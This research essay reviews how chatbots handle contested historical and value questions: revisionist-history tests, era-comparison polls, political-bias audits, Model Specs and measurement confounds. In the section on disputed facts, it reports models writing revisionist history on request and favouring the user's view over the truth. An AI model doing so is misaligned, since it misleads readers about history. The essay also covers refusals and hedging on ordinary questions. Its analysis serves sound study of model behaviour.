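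An answer can have correct facts and still frame them in terms of particular values, a problem that Stray also raises. It can be unclear, too, whether people are wrong. Americans who said that living standards were better in 1975 may have been thinking of housing, and a chatbot would need figures on housing costs to check whether they were right.

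## How deployed chatbots answer contested historical questions

Some historical disputes are about what happened, and others are about how to judge it. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages, while Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. Evidence can settle what happened, but whether life in the Soviet Union in 1957 was better than life in Russia today also depends on values.

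Whether a balanced answer is right depends on the question. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of issue in a test of 4,750 questions and answers, which has historical memory and national identity as one of its seven subject areas. An issue is a matter of *consensus* if law, science or ethical convention largely settles it, and an answer fails if it wavers or makes excuses for wrongdoing. An issue is a matter of *pluralism* if the conclusion depends on a person's beliefs, and an answer fails if it leaves out important viewpoints or pushes a single one.

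Most comparisons of eras involve questions of both fact and value. A chatbot that says "some people value safety more than income" is describing a real difference in values, but if it uses similar wording for a factual question, as in "some people think life expectancy has risen since 1975," it is hedging about a fact.

### When the facts are in dispute

The explosion in the Urals is one of 500 events in HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset that Ortu, Yook and colleagues used in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) to test how language models handle disputed facts. The events come from 45 countries and regions, and nearly all have happened since 1900. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist account, a distorted version that a government or political movement had promoted.

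A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a pair of debate arguments. One set of prompts was neutral, and a second pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". Three models, including the one that wrote the prompts, judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

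| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral prompts | Non-factual answers, pushing prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, outright endorsements of a revisionist account made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's non-factual answers. Leaving out or softening the worst facts was more common, and accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers. Grok-3-mini had the highest share of false balance, at 44.7%. Answers with false balance treated the two accounts as equally valid or presented both without concluding which was correct, much like hedged answers to questions of values.

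The rate of non-factual answers also varied with the format of the request. It was highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. A 280-character post leaves little room for the details that separate the two accounts. Similarly, a short answer about 1975 could omit facts that a longer one would include, even if the model's leanings were the same.

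Some of the errors look more like ignorance than revisionism. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming it. The model described a dam failure that never happened, and its answer had nothing in common with the official Soviet version.

The rates above 80% need even more careful interpretation, because those prompts asked for one-sided text. A model that writes a patriotic speech on request might still describe the event correctly to someone who asks what happened. The results do show that the models seldom refused or corrected the user, which is a problem if the user publishes the speech as history. The same compliance is easier to defend for a value judgement, because someone who asks for the best case that life was better in 1975 usually knows there is another side.

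Ortu and colleagues connect the compliance to earlier evidence that models trained on human feedback favour the user's view over the truth. Their test can't confirm the connection, because it included no base models or checkpoints from before preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, so it could have produced the compliance.

No professional historians took part, and the researchers themselves decided which events and facts counted. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the three judging models agreed with the human majority about 86% of the time. Some countries' figures are unreliable. Iran had the highest rate of non-factual answers, 53%, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event. Guinea's rate of 38% is more informative because it covers 50 events, and it may reflect how little English-language material exists about them.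 The five models are small or medium-sized, so the results may not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026.

### Moral questions from old opinion polls

*Time Machine Experiments* comes closer to comparing values across eras. It compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on English text published before 1930. The comparison uses 12 unfinished sentences adapted from moral questions in old American opinion polls. One, based on a 1936 question, is about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. Others concern the death penalty, spanking, abortion and interracial marriage.

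The researchers asked each model to complete a sentence with a one-word judgement and then, in a second request, to give a reason. They repeated this 25 times for each sentence, for a total of 300 judgements per model. In 94 of GPT-5.5's 300 judgements (31%), the word described the question instead of taking a position on it, as "debatable" would.

GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side fairly often, even when the format left almost no room to hedge. But it took a side in more than two-thirds of the attempts, so it is generally able to give moral verdicts. Its verdicts on any given sentence tended to be the same word, which resembles the loss of variety that other researchers have measured after training.

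For the main experiment, the researchers required GPT-5.5 to choose a positive or negative judgement. They recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned each to one of the two models. Participants chatted with the model, tried to predict how it would complete four of the 12 sentences, and then chatted with it again. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 sentences. One participant accused GPT-5.5 of a "strong liberal bias", but the model looked more opinionated than it would have if it had been allowed to avoid the question.

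Before and after the session, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. A negative difference (today minus 100 years ago) means the participant saw a moral decline, a belief that psychologists have argued is an illusion.

| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's rating minus the past's, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
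| Today's rating minus the past's, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Average change | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Talking to Talkie reduced the perceived decline by 0.79 points more than talking to GPT-5.5 did (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Nearly all of the change came from a lower opinion of the past. In the Talkie group, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed. The share who said that people value morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% in the Talkie group and from 54% to 50% in the GPT-5.5 group.

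A conversation with a model can therefore change how someone compares two eras, at least for a few minutes. The median session lasted 22 minutes, and the researchers didn't test participants again later. The topics discussed may explain part of the effect. People who talked to Talkie often asked about women, race and homosexuality, where attitudes have changed most, and then gave lower ratings for kindness and honesty. If they had asked about neighbours or charity, they might have thought better of the past. The standard used to compare eras can thus affect the verdict even when the user chooses it.

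The experiment can't show what preference training contributes. GPT-5.5 and Talkie differ in size, ability, writing style, pretraining text and almost every later stage of training. An obvious explanation for their opposite moral judgements is that Talkie learned from text published before 1930 and GPT-5.5 from modern text. Participants also knew that Talkie was a historical model, which could have changed how they interpreted its answers. Talkie's developers have released a similar model trained on modern web text, and comparing it with Talkie would remove several of these differences.

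Talkie isn't a reliable guide to what people in 1930 thought either. Its judgements matched majority opinion on only five of the eight questions taken from Gallup polls, the earliest of which date from 1936. Its training text also overrepresents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved.

### Ranking presidents in Missouri

Public disputes about chatbots often begin with one set of answers to a single question. On 23 June 2025, for example, MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative advocacy group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five American presidents from best to worst "specifically in regards to antisemitism".

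| Chatbot | Donald Trump's place | Web search, according to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Last | Yes |
| Gemini | Last | Yes |
| Meta AI | Last | Yes |
| Copilot | Declined to rank | Yes |
| Grok | First | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | First | Not used |

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta the following month. In the letter to Microsoft, dated 9 July, Bailey (2025) suggested that answers from its chatbot, Copilot, might break the state's law against deceptive business practices. He demanded internal documents, including records of the training data and design decisions behind the ranking. He also wrote that Copilot had rated Trump last, but according to the test he cited, Copilot was the only chatbot that declined to answer.

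A ranking of presidents on antisemitism depends on the standard used, as a verdict on 1975 does. The standard could be policy towards Israel, public remarks about Jews, action against hate crimes or the number of antisemitic incidents during the presidency. In a press release, the Missouri Attorney General's Office called the ranking a "straightforward historical question". Bailey cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and his signing of the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel and Arab states. Both facts can be checked, but they don't determine which standard to use.

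The chatbots used the same event in opposite ways. Gemini and ChatGPT counted Trump's comments after a 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville against him. DeepSeek listed his condemnation of extremism after the rally as one reason for ranking him first. Grok mentioned the criticism but added that he later condemned neo-Nazis. A fact-checker could compare each statement with the transcript, but that would not produce a ranking.

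Search results may also have affected the answers. Meta AI ranked Joe Biden first while acknowledging that its search results contained no direct information on his position. All three chatbots that ranked Trump last had access to web search, and neither of the two that ranked him first is on the group's list of chatbots that used it. Six answers are far too few to show that search caused the difference, because the systems also came from different companies and had different training. But the pattern makes search as plausible a cause as human ratings.

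The letters could also influence later answers. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier argued that a state can't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's products rank a president. She based this on *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled for the NRA, a gun-rights group that had accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it. Another law professor, Evelyn Douek, pointed out that companies may give in anyway if they think it is politically safer. A company that gave in could add a rule against ranking politicians, and users would then see more refusals even though raters' preferences hadn't changed.

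### Governments that set limits

China's 2023 measures on public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the country's image. These rules give Chinese companies a reason to keep their chatbots from judging the country's past leaders, even if users would prefer that they did.

In July 2025, researchers from MRC Free Speech America asked seven chatbots for a one-word answer on whether various leaders were good at their jobs. According to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, DeepSeek hedged on most of them, calling them "controversial", "complex" or "subjective", but refused to answer about Mao Zedong or Xi Jinping.

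The law is a plausible reason for the refusals about Mao, but the test didn't examine how DeepSeek produced them. The company could have trained the model to refuse, using example answers or ratings, or added a filter that blocks certain names. The model might also have learned some of this avoidance from Chinese text in its pretraining data.

Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in The Washington Post, that Trump signed an executive order stating that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order applies to models that US federal agencies buy, so it gives companies a commercial reason to avoid apparent bias. Companies must still decide what neutrality requires. On the Missouri question, they could defend a refusal, a list of arguments for each president, or a ranking by number of incidents as neutral.

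### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes the rules it intends its models to follow in its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several rules from the February 2025 version that apply to era comparisons. The model should assume an objective point of view by default. It should also be willing to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and no topic is off limits as long as the answer stays within the safety rules. OpenAI said it wanted thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

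Under these rules, refusing to discuss 1975 would be a fault. A hedged answer with accurate figures would be the natural default, and a user could still ask for the strongest case for either year. The rules and human raters' preferences therefore favour similar answers, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The rules could explain some of the compliance that Ortu and colleagues found, although another rule in the same document forbids lying.

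TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. This objection also applies to value framing. For the 1975 question, that context might be life expectancy, crime or the legal position of women, and each choice helps one side.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to a question like "Why was everyone happier in 1975?", which assumes that people were happier then than now. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

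Another of the five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot could serve that aim by laying out the evidence and leaving the verdict on 1975 to the user, or by giving a verdict with reasons the user can check. OpenAI also removed most of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on matters of style such as length and layout.

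In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general approach to contested questions has probably not changed much. Models' behaviour can still fall short of the published rules. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Reuters story summarised by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

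Anthropic also trains Claude with a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. A spokesperson told Schaul that the company trains Claude "to treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests for bias before each release. Equal treatment differs slightly from neutrality, because a chatbot could write equally good essays arguing for 1975 and for 2025 on request and still lean towards one of them when a user asked for its own view.

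### How the answers compare with the rules

In a test published in June 2026, Schaul asked leading models more than two dozen political questions each, limited the answers to 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided. Google's Gemini included both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", used left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

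The result for Gab's Arya suggests that a developer's stated values don't reliably determine what a model writes. Pretraining text or copied example answers could have had more influence than Gab's intentions, but the test doesn't show which did.

OpenAI's result seems to conflict with its rule about objectivity, but the method may have exaggerated the problem. Answers were limited to 30 words, compared with about 50 in the PRISM conversations, and a model that would normally describe two positions may have kept only one. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that Claude usually has more room for context. The limit can't explain everything, because Gemini included both sides within it. Stray and colleagues also found a lean in longer answers, though a smaller one. Liberals approved of GPT 5.4's default answers more than conservatives did.

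OpenAI said it couldn't replicate Schaul's findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Schaul had asked each question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable, so random variation probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The companies may have used different settings. Schaul reached the models through an API, the interface for software developers, and added his own instructions on length and style, which ordinary users of the apps would not have had.

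Presenting both sides can also be the wrong answer. Gemini gave arguments for and against using the American military to conquer new territory for its resources, and no other model made a case for conquest. Schaul notes that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position. Whether Gemini's answer was fair depends on whether people can still legitimately disagree about wars of conquest or law and ethics have settled the question, and counting left-leaning and right-leaning arguments can't determine that.

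Users seem to like balanced answers. Schaul took his questions from a study that surveyed 10,000 Americans, and one of its researchers, Andrew Hall, said people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party. Stray and colleagues instead found a slight preference for answers that agreed with the user, so which answers people prefer, and by how much, may depend on the test. Either way, ratings from people like these would give a developer little reason to train a model to argue for only one side. The one-sided answers in Schaul's test are therefore more likely to come from something other than ratings, such as pretraining text, example answers or the word limit, unless OpenAI's raters differ greatly from the public.

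### Many causes, one visible answer

Someone who asks a chatbot about 1975 sees only the final answer. The company may have added a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A search tool may have supplied articles, and a separate filter may have blocked or replaced a draft. Any of these could affect the answer, as could the model's training.

Copilot's refusal to rank the presidents could have several causes, and it would look the same in each case. Microsoft might filter questions about politicians or use the system prompt to tell the model to avoid them. The model might also have learned to refuse from example answers or from raters who followed a company rule. It is less likely to have learned this from raters following their own taste, since participants in PRISM and Chatbot Arena liked refusals so little.

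Asking a chatbot the same question more often doesn't show whether ratings or a system prompt made it hedge. Suppose either one alone would make it hedge about 1975 in 95% of conversations. Each hedged answer then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.95/0.95, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. A researcher who collects a thousand answers learns only how often the chatbot hedges, though very precisely.

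Comparing a chatbot's answers over time is also unreliable, because companies change more than the model. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". An outsider who compared answers from before and after could easily have attributed the difference to new preference training. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that in October OpenAI made GPT-6's chat answers more concise and less flattering on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Two people who asked GPT-6 about 1975 on the same day could therefore have received different kinds of answer if they were on different plans.

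Written rules and ratings may not be separate causes of a chatbot's hedging. In one study, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to prompts where the ideal response was a matter of opinion. It compared their reasoning with its own principles and with explanations from a "Model Spec Ranker", a tool that ranks answers according to the written rules. If a company trained a chatbot on rankings from such a tool, the rules would reach the model as preference data. The chatbot's hedging would then come from preference optimisation, but not from what human raters liked.

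Researchers who use a model through an API can remove some of these layers by supplying their own system prompt and leaving out web search. API access doesn't reveal how the company trained the model, and the answers may differ from those the public sees. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but kept it available to developers. Researchers can still ask it the 12 moral questions from *Time Machine Experiments*, but they can no longer check how it would have answered them in ChatGPT.

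## Confounds, and a study design that would separate them

If a chatbot chooses 1975 far less often than the public does, a researcher has to rule out other causes before attributing the difference to the ratings used in preference training. The format of the question, the software that scored the answers, or slightly different wording in the public survey can each create a difference or hide a real one. Researchers have measured most of these effects, though rarely on questions about the past.

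### Multiple choice and the 2023 dispute

In 2023 a widely reported paper concluded from 62 questions that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. But when the newsletter AI Snake Oil put the same questions to ChatGPT for *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% of them and answered 8% directly, while GPT-3.5 declined 53% and answered 39%. With multiple-choice versions of the questions, both models answered directly about 80% of the time.

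The original paper tested an older model, text-davinci-003, with a prompt that allowed only four levels of agreement and no explanation. That model never declined. The prompt also asked how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer, and a critic, Colin Fraser, found that swapping the order of the two parties made the model agree with Republicans most of the time. AI Snake Oil counted hedged answers as refusals, so its figures also need some care.

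A multiple-choice version of the 1975 question could therefore hide a chatbot's hedging and make a weak preference that users would never see look like an opinion. Researchers can control for this by asking the same model both the multiple-choice and open-ended versions, with "no preference" and "don't know" among the listed options.

Even in open conversation, a model's response can depend on whether the user asks for its opinion or argues for a position. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations where the user asked directly for its opinion. When the user argued for a position instead, no model refused in more than 1% of conversations. "Was life better in 1975?" and "Life was obviously better in 1975" may get different kinds of answer, so a study should test them separately.

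*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for two of three models, answers to Pew's questions were about as far from the public's in an open-ended format as in a multiple-choice one. But similar distances can come from different errors. For example, a chatbot could choose 2025 too often in one format and hedge too often in the other.

### Option order and wording

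The order of the options can also shift answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If "1975" counts as 0 and "2025" as 1, a shift of that size would change the share of answers choosing "2025" by 20 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the model's size, about 3.5 billion parameters, was partly responsible. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options changed average scores by only about 0.03.

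Researchers usually control for option order by reversing the options in half of the trials, but averaging the two orders can hide the bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose 1975 half the time and 2025 half the time, so it will look evenly divided even though the years don't affect its answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this pattern position lock. Reporting the results for each order separately would reveal it. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can reverse the options automatically and remove "don't know", which lets researchers measure the effect of each change.

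Small changes to the question may matter more. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally, and the researchers placed its neutral passages on a scale between its two sets of arguments. Differences among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic accounted for 88% of the variation in placement. This did not change when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choices, so the variation came from differences between the prompts.

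Those prompts also differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they mentioned, so simple rewordings of the 1975 question would probably have less effect. Still, asking one version a hundred times gives a precise result for that version and a poor one for the question in general. If a study collects N answers, with m answers to each wording, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Forty wordings with ten answers each give 400 answers that are worth about 73 independent ones. Two hundred wordings with two answers each also give 400, but these are worth about 267.

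### Option probabilities and written answers

A model's most probable option letter often differs from the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models on 414 Pew questions about public issues. The letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained part of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing.

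The probabilities also shifted easily when the prompt changed. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model gave "C" the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, five of the six models were more consistent in their written answers than in their probabilities.

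If a study uses probabilities for the base model and written answers for the finished one, the gap between the two measures could look like an effect of training. The models in this test are old, and the larger ones followed the format better, so the gap may have narrowed since. The safest approach is to collect written answers from every checkpoint and treat probabilities as a secondary measure.

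### Prompt language

Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the effects of language, topic and model on the 12% of variation that the wording of the prompts did not explain. Language accounted for 62% of it, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explained about five times as much variation as the model, but only about 7.5% of the total. The effect of language differed from topic to topic, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

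Each language had only one set of translated phrases, so the result may partly reflect the translator's choices. When comparing eras, a chatbot may also answer a question in French as a question about France and one in Korean as a question about South Korea, where public opinion is very different. If its verdict changes with the language, the cause could be what it has learned about each country.

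Naming the country in every prompt and asking about each country in every language would separate the effect of the country from that of the language. If a chatbot gives the same answer about France in English and in French, but a different one about South Korea, then the country matters rather than the language. A second, independent translation of each question would show how much the answers depend on the translator.

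### Answer length and reasoning effort

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested the base and finished versions of five models on everyday moral dilemmas. They inferred each model's values from short decisions and from longer answers containing five, ten or 20 arguments. For the longer answers, they told the model to put its most important values first. The values in the short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Among the longer answers, those with ten and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those with five.

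A chatbot could lead with incomes in a short answer about 1975 and with safe streets in a long one. Preference optimisation can make answers longer, so an apparent change in values between checkpoints from before and after it could come from the change in length. Researchers should compare checkpoints at fixed lengths, such as 50 and 300 words, and also let each model choose its own length to see what users would receive.

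Many models can also reason before answering, which has inconsistent effects on neutrality. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for opinions on 20 subjects and scored the strength of their answers from 0 (always neutral or refusing) to 1 (always extreme).

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 |
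| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Because Kour and colleagues counted refusals as neutral, a higher score could mean stronger opinions or fewer refusals. Results from other tests differ on whether reasoning reduces refusals. In *PowerBench* (2026), which uses requests that would shift power, reasoning multiplied the odds of refusal by 0.31 at a low setting and by 0.21 at a higher one. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would refuse about 17% at the higher setting. But for one type of request, refusals fell by 41 percentage points in Grok 4.3 and by at most one point in three other models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found changes of at most 1.5 points in all four models it tested.

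These effects are too uneven for a general correction. Researchers should compare checkpoints under the same reasoning setting and repeat the test with reasoning on and off. They should also confirm that the setting works as intended, because a model may not reason every time it is allowed to.

### Hidden parts of the chat interface

Researchers often query a model through its API because it is easier to use than the public chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of 6.5 percentage points between the two across 45 combinations of system and test. Adding an approximation of the chatbot's system prompt reduced the gap only to 6.4 points. Behaviour in conversation can differ much more. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the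 API.

A system prompt can also change answers without much change in the overall score. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7 with opposing political requests. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised the consistency of its tone from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered the consistency of its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. The average of the two consistency scores fell only from 51.8% to 51.6%.

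If similar instructions made a chatbot hedge about 1975, an API test would miss the effect, while researchers testing the public chatbot might attribute it to training. An open model that researchers run themselves has no hidden instructions or software around it, so it is the better choice for studying causes. For a commercial chatbot, they should test both the API and the public version, use new accounts with no stored history, and record the model version and date. Timoneda found that the political behaviour of deployed assistants varied with what users had revealed about themselves and changed between versions.

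### Judges that disagree about hedging

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many studies use an AI model to classify them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models as judges on 14 tasks, including rating how much a political answer hedged or refused. Repeating the request or changing it trivially altered between 2% and 9% of each judge's verdicts, averaged over all the tasks. When the researchers expressed mild doubt about a yes-or-no verdict on hedging, the judges changed it 11.9% of the time. When the researchers claimed that other reviewers disagreed, the judges changed 54% of these verdicts and 69.2% of their verdicts on refusal.

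These figures don't measure error rates in an ordinary study, where nobody argues with the judge. But a judge can give a stable verdict that another judge would reject. Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI judges grade the same pairs of passages, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the judge. One judge therefore found about five times as many uneven pairs as another. All three agreed on which topics were worst and which way the models leaned, so AI judges may be better at comparing answers than at measuring how often chatbots hedge.

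A consistent bias in the judge can still distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a judge labels short hedged answers as refusals but labels long ones correctly. If preference optimisation makes answers longer, the judge's labels will show fewer refusals and more hedging, even though only the length has changed.

The best control is to have people code the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. If there are too many to code by hand, people can code a sample and use it to train a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained a model this way to identify which survey option was chosen in a written answer. Its accuracy was 35% with no examples, 96% after training on 80 human-coded answers and 99% after 1,000. Recognising a hedged answer is harder than recognising a chosen option, so people would still need to check the classifier in every language.

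### Repeated answers are not respondents

A thousand answers from one chatbot vary for different reasons than answers from a thousand people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared the two kinds of variation. They described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey to two models and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as those people. Among the real people, much of the variation remained after accounting for the characteristics in the descriptions. Repeating the same description to a model produced only 12% as much variation as remained among the real people.

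Giving the model a wider range of people to imitate creates the opposite problem. The descriptions of these people accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in real people's. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. On the 1975 question, almost all simulated Baby Boomers might choose 1975, although only 54% of real ones did.

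A close match in percentages can also hide this difference. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) points out that a 60% share in a survey could come from stable differences between people or from each person having a 60% chance of giving that answer. One answer per person can't distinguish the two. The 44% who chose 1975 could be firm believers, people who might answer differently next week, or a mixture. Asking the same people again would help to show which. A chatbot's percentages show only how likely a user is to receive each kind of answer. Researchers should describe them that way and not report a thousand repetitions as a sample of a thousand people.

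### Matching one survey question

The survey itself can also create a difference between chatbot and human answers. In the American results from Ipsos, 49% chose 1975, 20% chose 2025 and 31% chose neither. A fair comparison requires asking a chatbot the same question, but several parts of that question mean something different when the respondent is a machine.

The Ipsos question opens with "If you had to make a choice", which a chatbot may treat as an instruction to pick a side. It then asks about being born, so the chatbot may reply that it was never born and skip the comparison. A researcher could instead ask what a typical person would choose, but rewording can alter the result. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models simulate American voters. Rewording the questions, partly by putting them in the third person,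 brought two models closer to real people's answers, but most of the gains didn't reliably extend beyond the questions tested. A better design would keep the exact wording and add the Ipsos questions about happiness, safety and living standards, which don't involve being born.

Dates matter because the options refer to "50 years ago, in 1975" and "today, in 2025". In December 2026, both descriptions are wrong, so a chatbot that knows the date may correct the question instead of answering it. The prompt could state that it is September 2025, when the survey ended, but this would not remove the effect of later events on public opinion, which can change quickly. Running a new survey at the same time as the chatbot test would solve both problems.

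Population is easier to control. A researcher should name the United States in the prompt and compare the answers with the American results, not the 30-country average. The American sample covers adults aged 18 to 74 who answered online, so it leaves out the oldest people who remember 1975.

How a study treats people who take no side can change its result more than any of these. When Ipsos asked whether people were happier in 1975, 16% across all countries said "about the same" and 13% said they didn't know. Only the first group made a judgement, and a chatbot's hedged answer could resemble either response. The 31% of Americans who chose neither year also fall into two categories, with 21% and 10% of respondents. Dropping everyone who chose neither would raise the American share for 1975 from 49% to 71%.

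Survey organisations and researchers differ in how they record answers that don't choose one of the main options. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) counts telephone respondents who say they don't know as "no answer", unless "not sure" was one of the options. Chapala and colleagues left out answers that did not choose a main option, which removed between 0.3% and 13.7% of respondents, depending on the question. When asking a chatbot about 1975, a researcher should offer it every option that people had and keep all the categories in the comparison.

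### One starting point, several sets of ratings

Controls for format, language and scoring let researchers measure a difference accurately, but finding its cause requires an experiment in which only the ratings change. The closest existing experiment is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They trained three base models on 11 mixtures of survey answers, in which the share of examples reflecting one demographic group's views ranged from 0% to 100%. They also compared five training sequences made up of SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers from the model.

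Liu and colleagues found that, on questions covered by the training, models usually became more one-sided than the data mixtures they had learned from. A second round of SFT on balanced data could remove an existing preference, but DPO on balanced data left most of it. A model can therefore carry opinions from SFT through preference optimisation, so every run in a test of ratings should start from the same SFT checkpoint. The experiment can't explain hedging, because the models chose from listed options and were trained on the most common answer in each group.

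A study of the 1975 question could adapt this design, starting with one open base model whose pretraining data are public. People would write the SFT examples, so that the model would not copy neutrality from earlier chatbots. After saving the SFT checkpoint, the researchers would create perhaps 10,000 pairs of answers to other contested questions. Each pair would contain one hedged and one committed answer of similar length, tone and accuracy, and the committed answers would support each side equally often. No pair would compare eras, so any change in the model's answers to the 1975 question would come from a general habit it had learned.

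Three preference runs would use exactly the same pairs with different labels:

- In the first, the hedged answer is always the preferred one.
- In the second, a coin toss decides which answer is preferred, so the labels ignore hedging.
- In the third, the committed answer is always the preferred one.

The researchers would keep the algorithm, learning rate, β and data order the same. They would repeat each run several times with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

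These artificial labels would show how ratings can change a chatbot's answers, but not which answers raters prefer. Two more training runs would therefore use real people's choices on the same pairs. In one run, raters would follow their own taste, and in the other, a separate group would follow a written rule that favours answers describing several viewpoints. Assigning raters at random would make the groups comparable.

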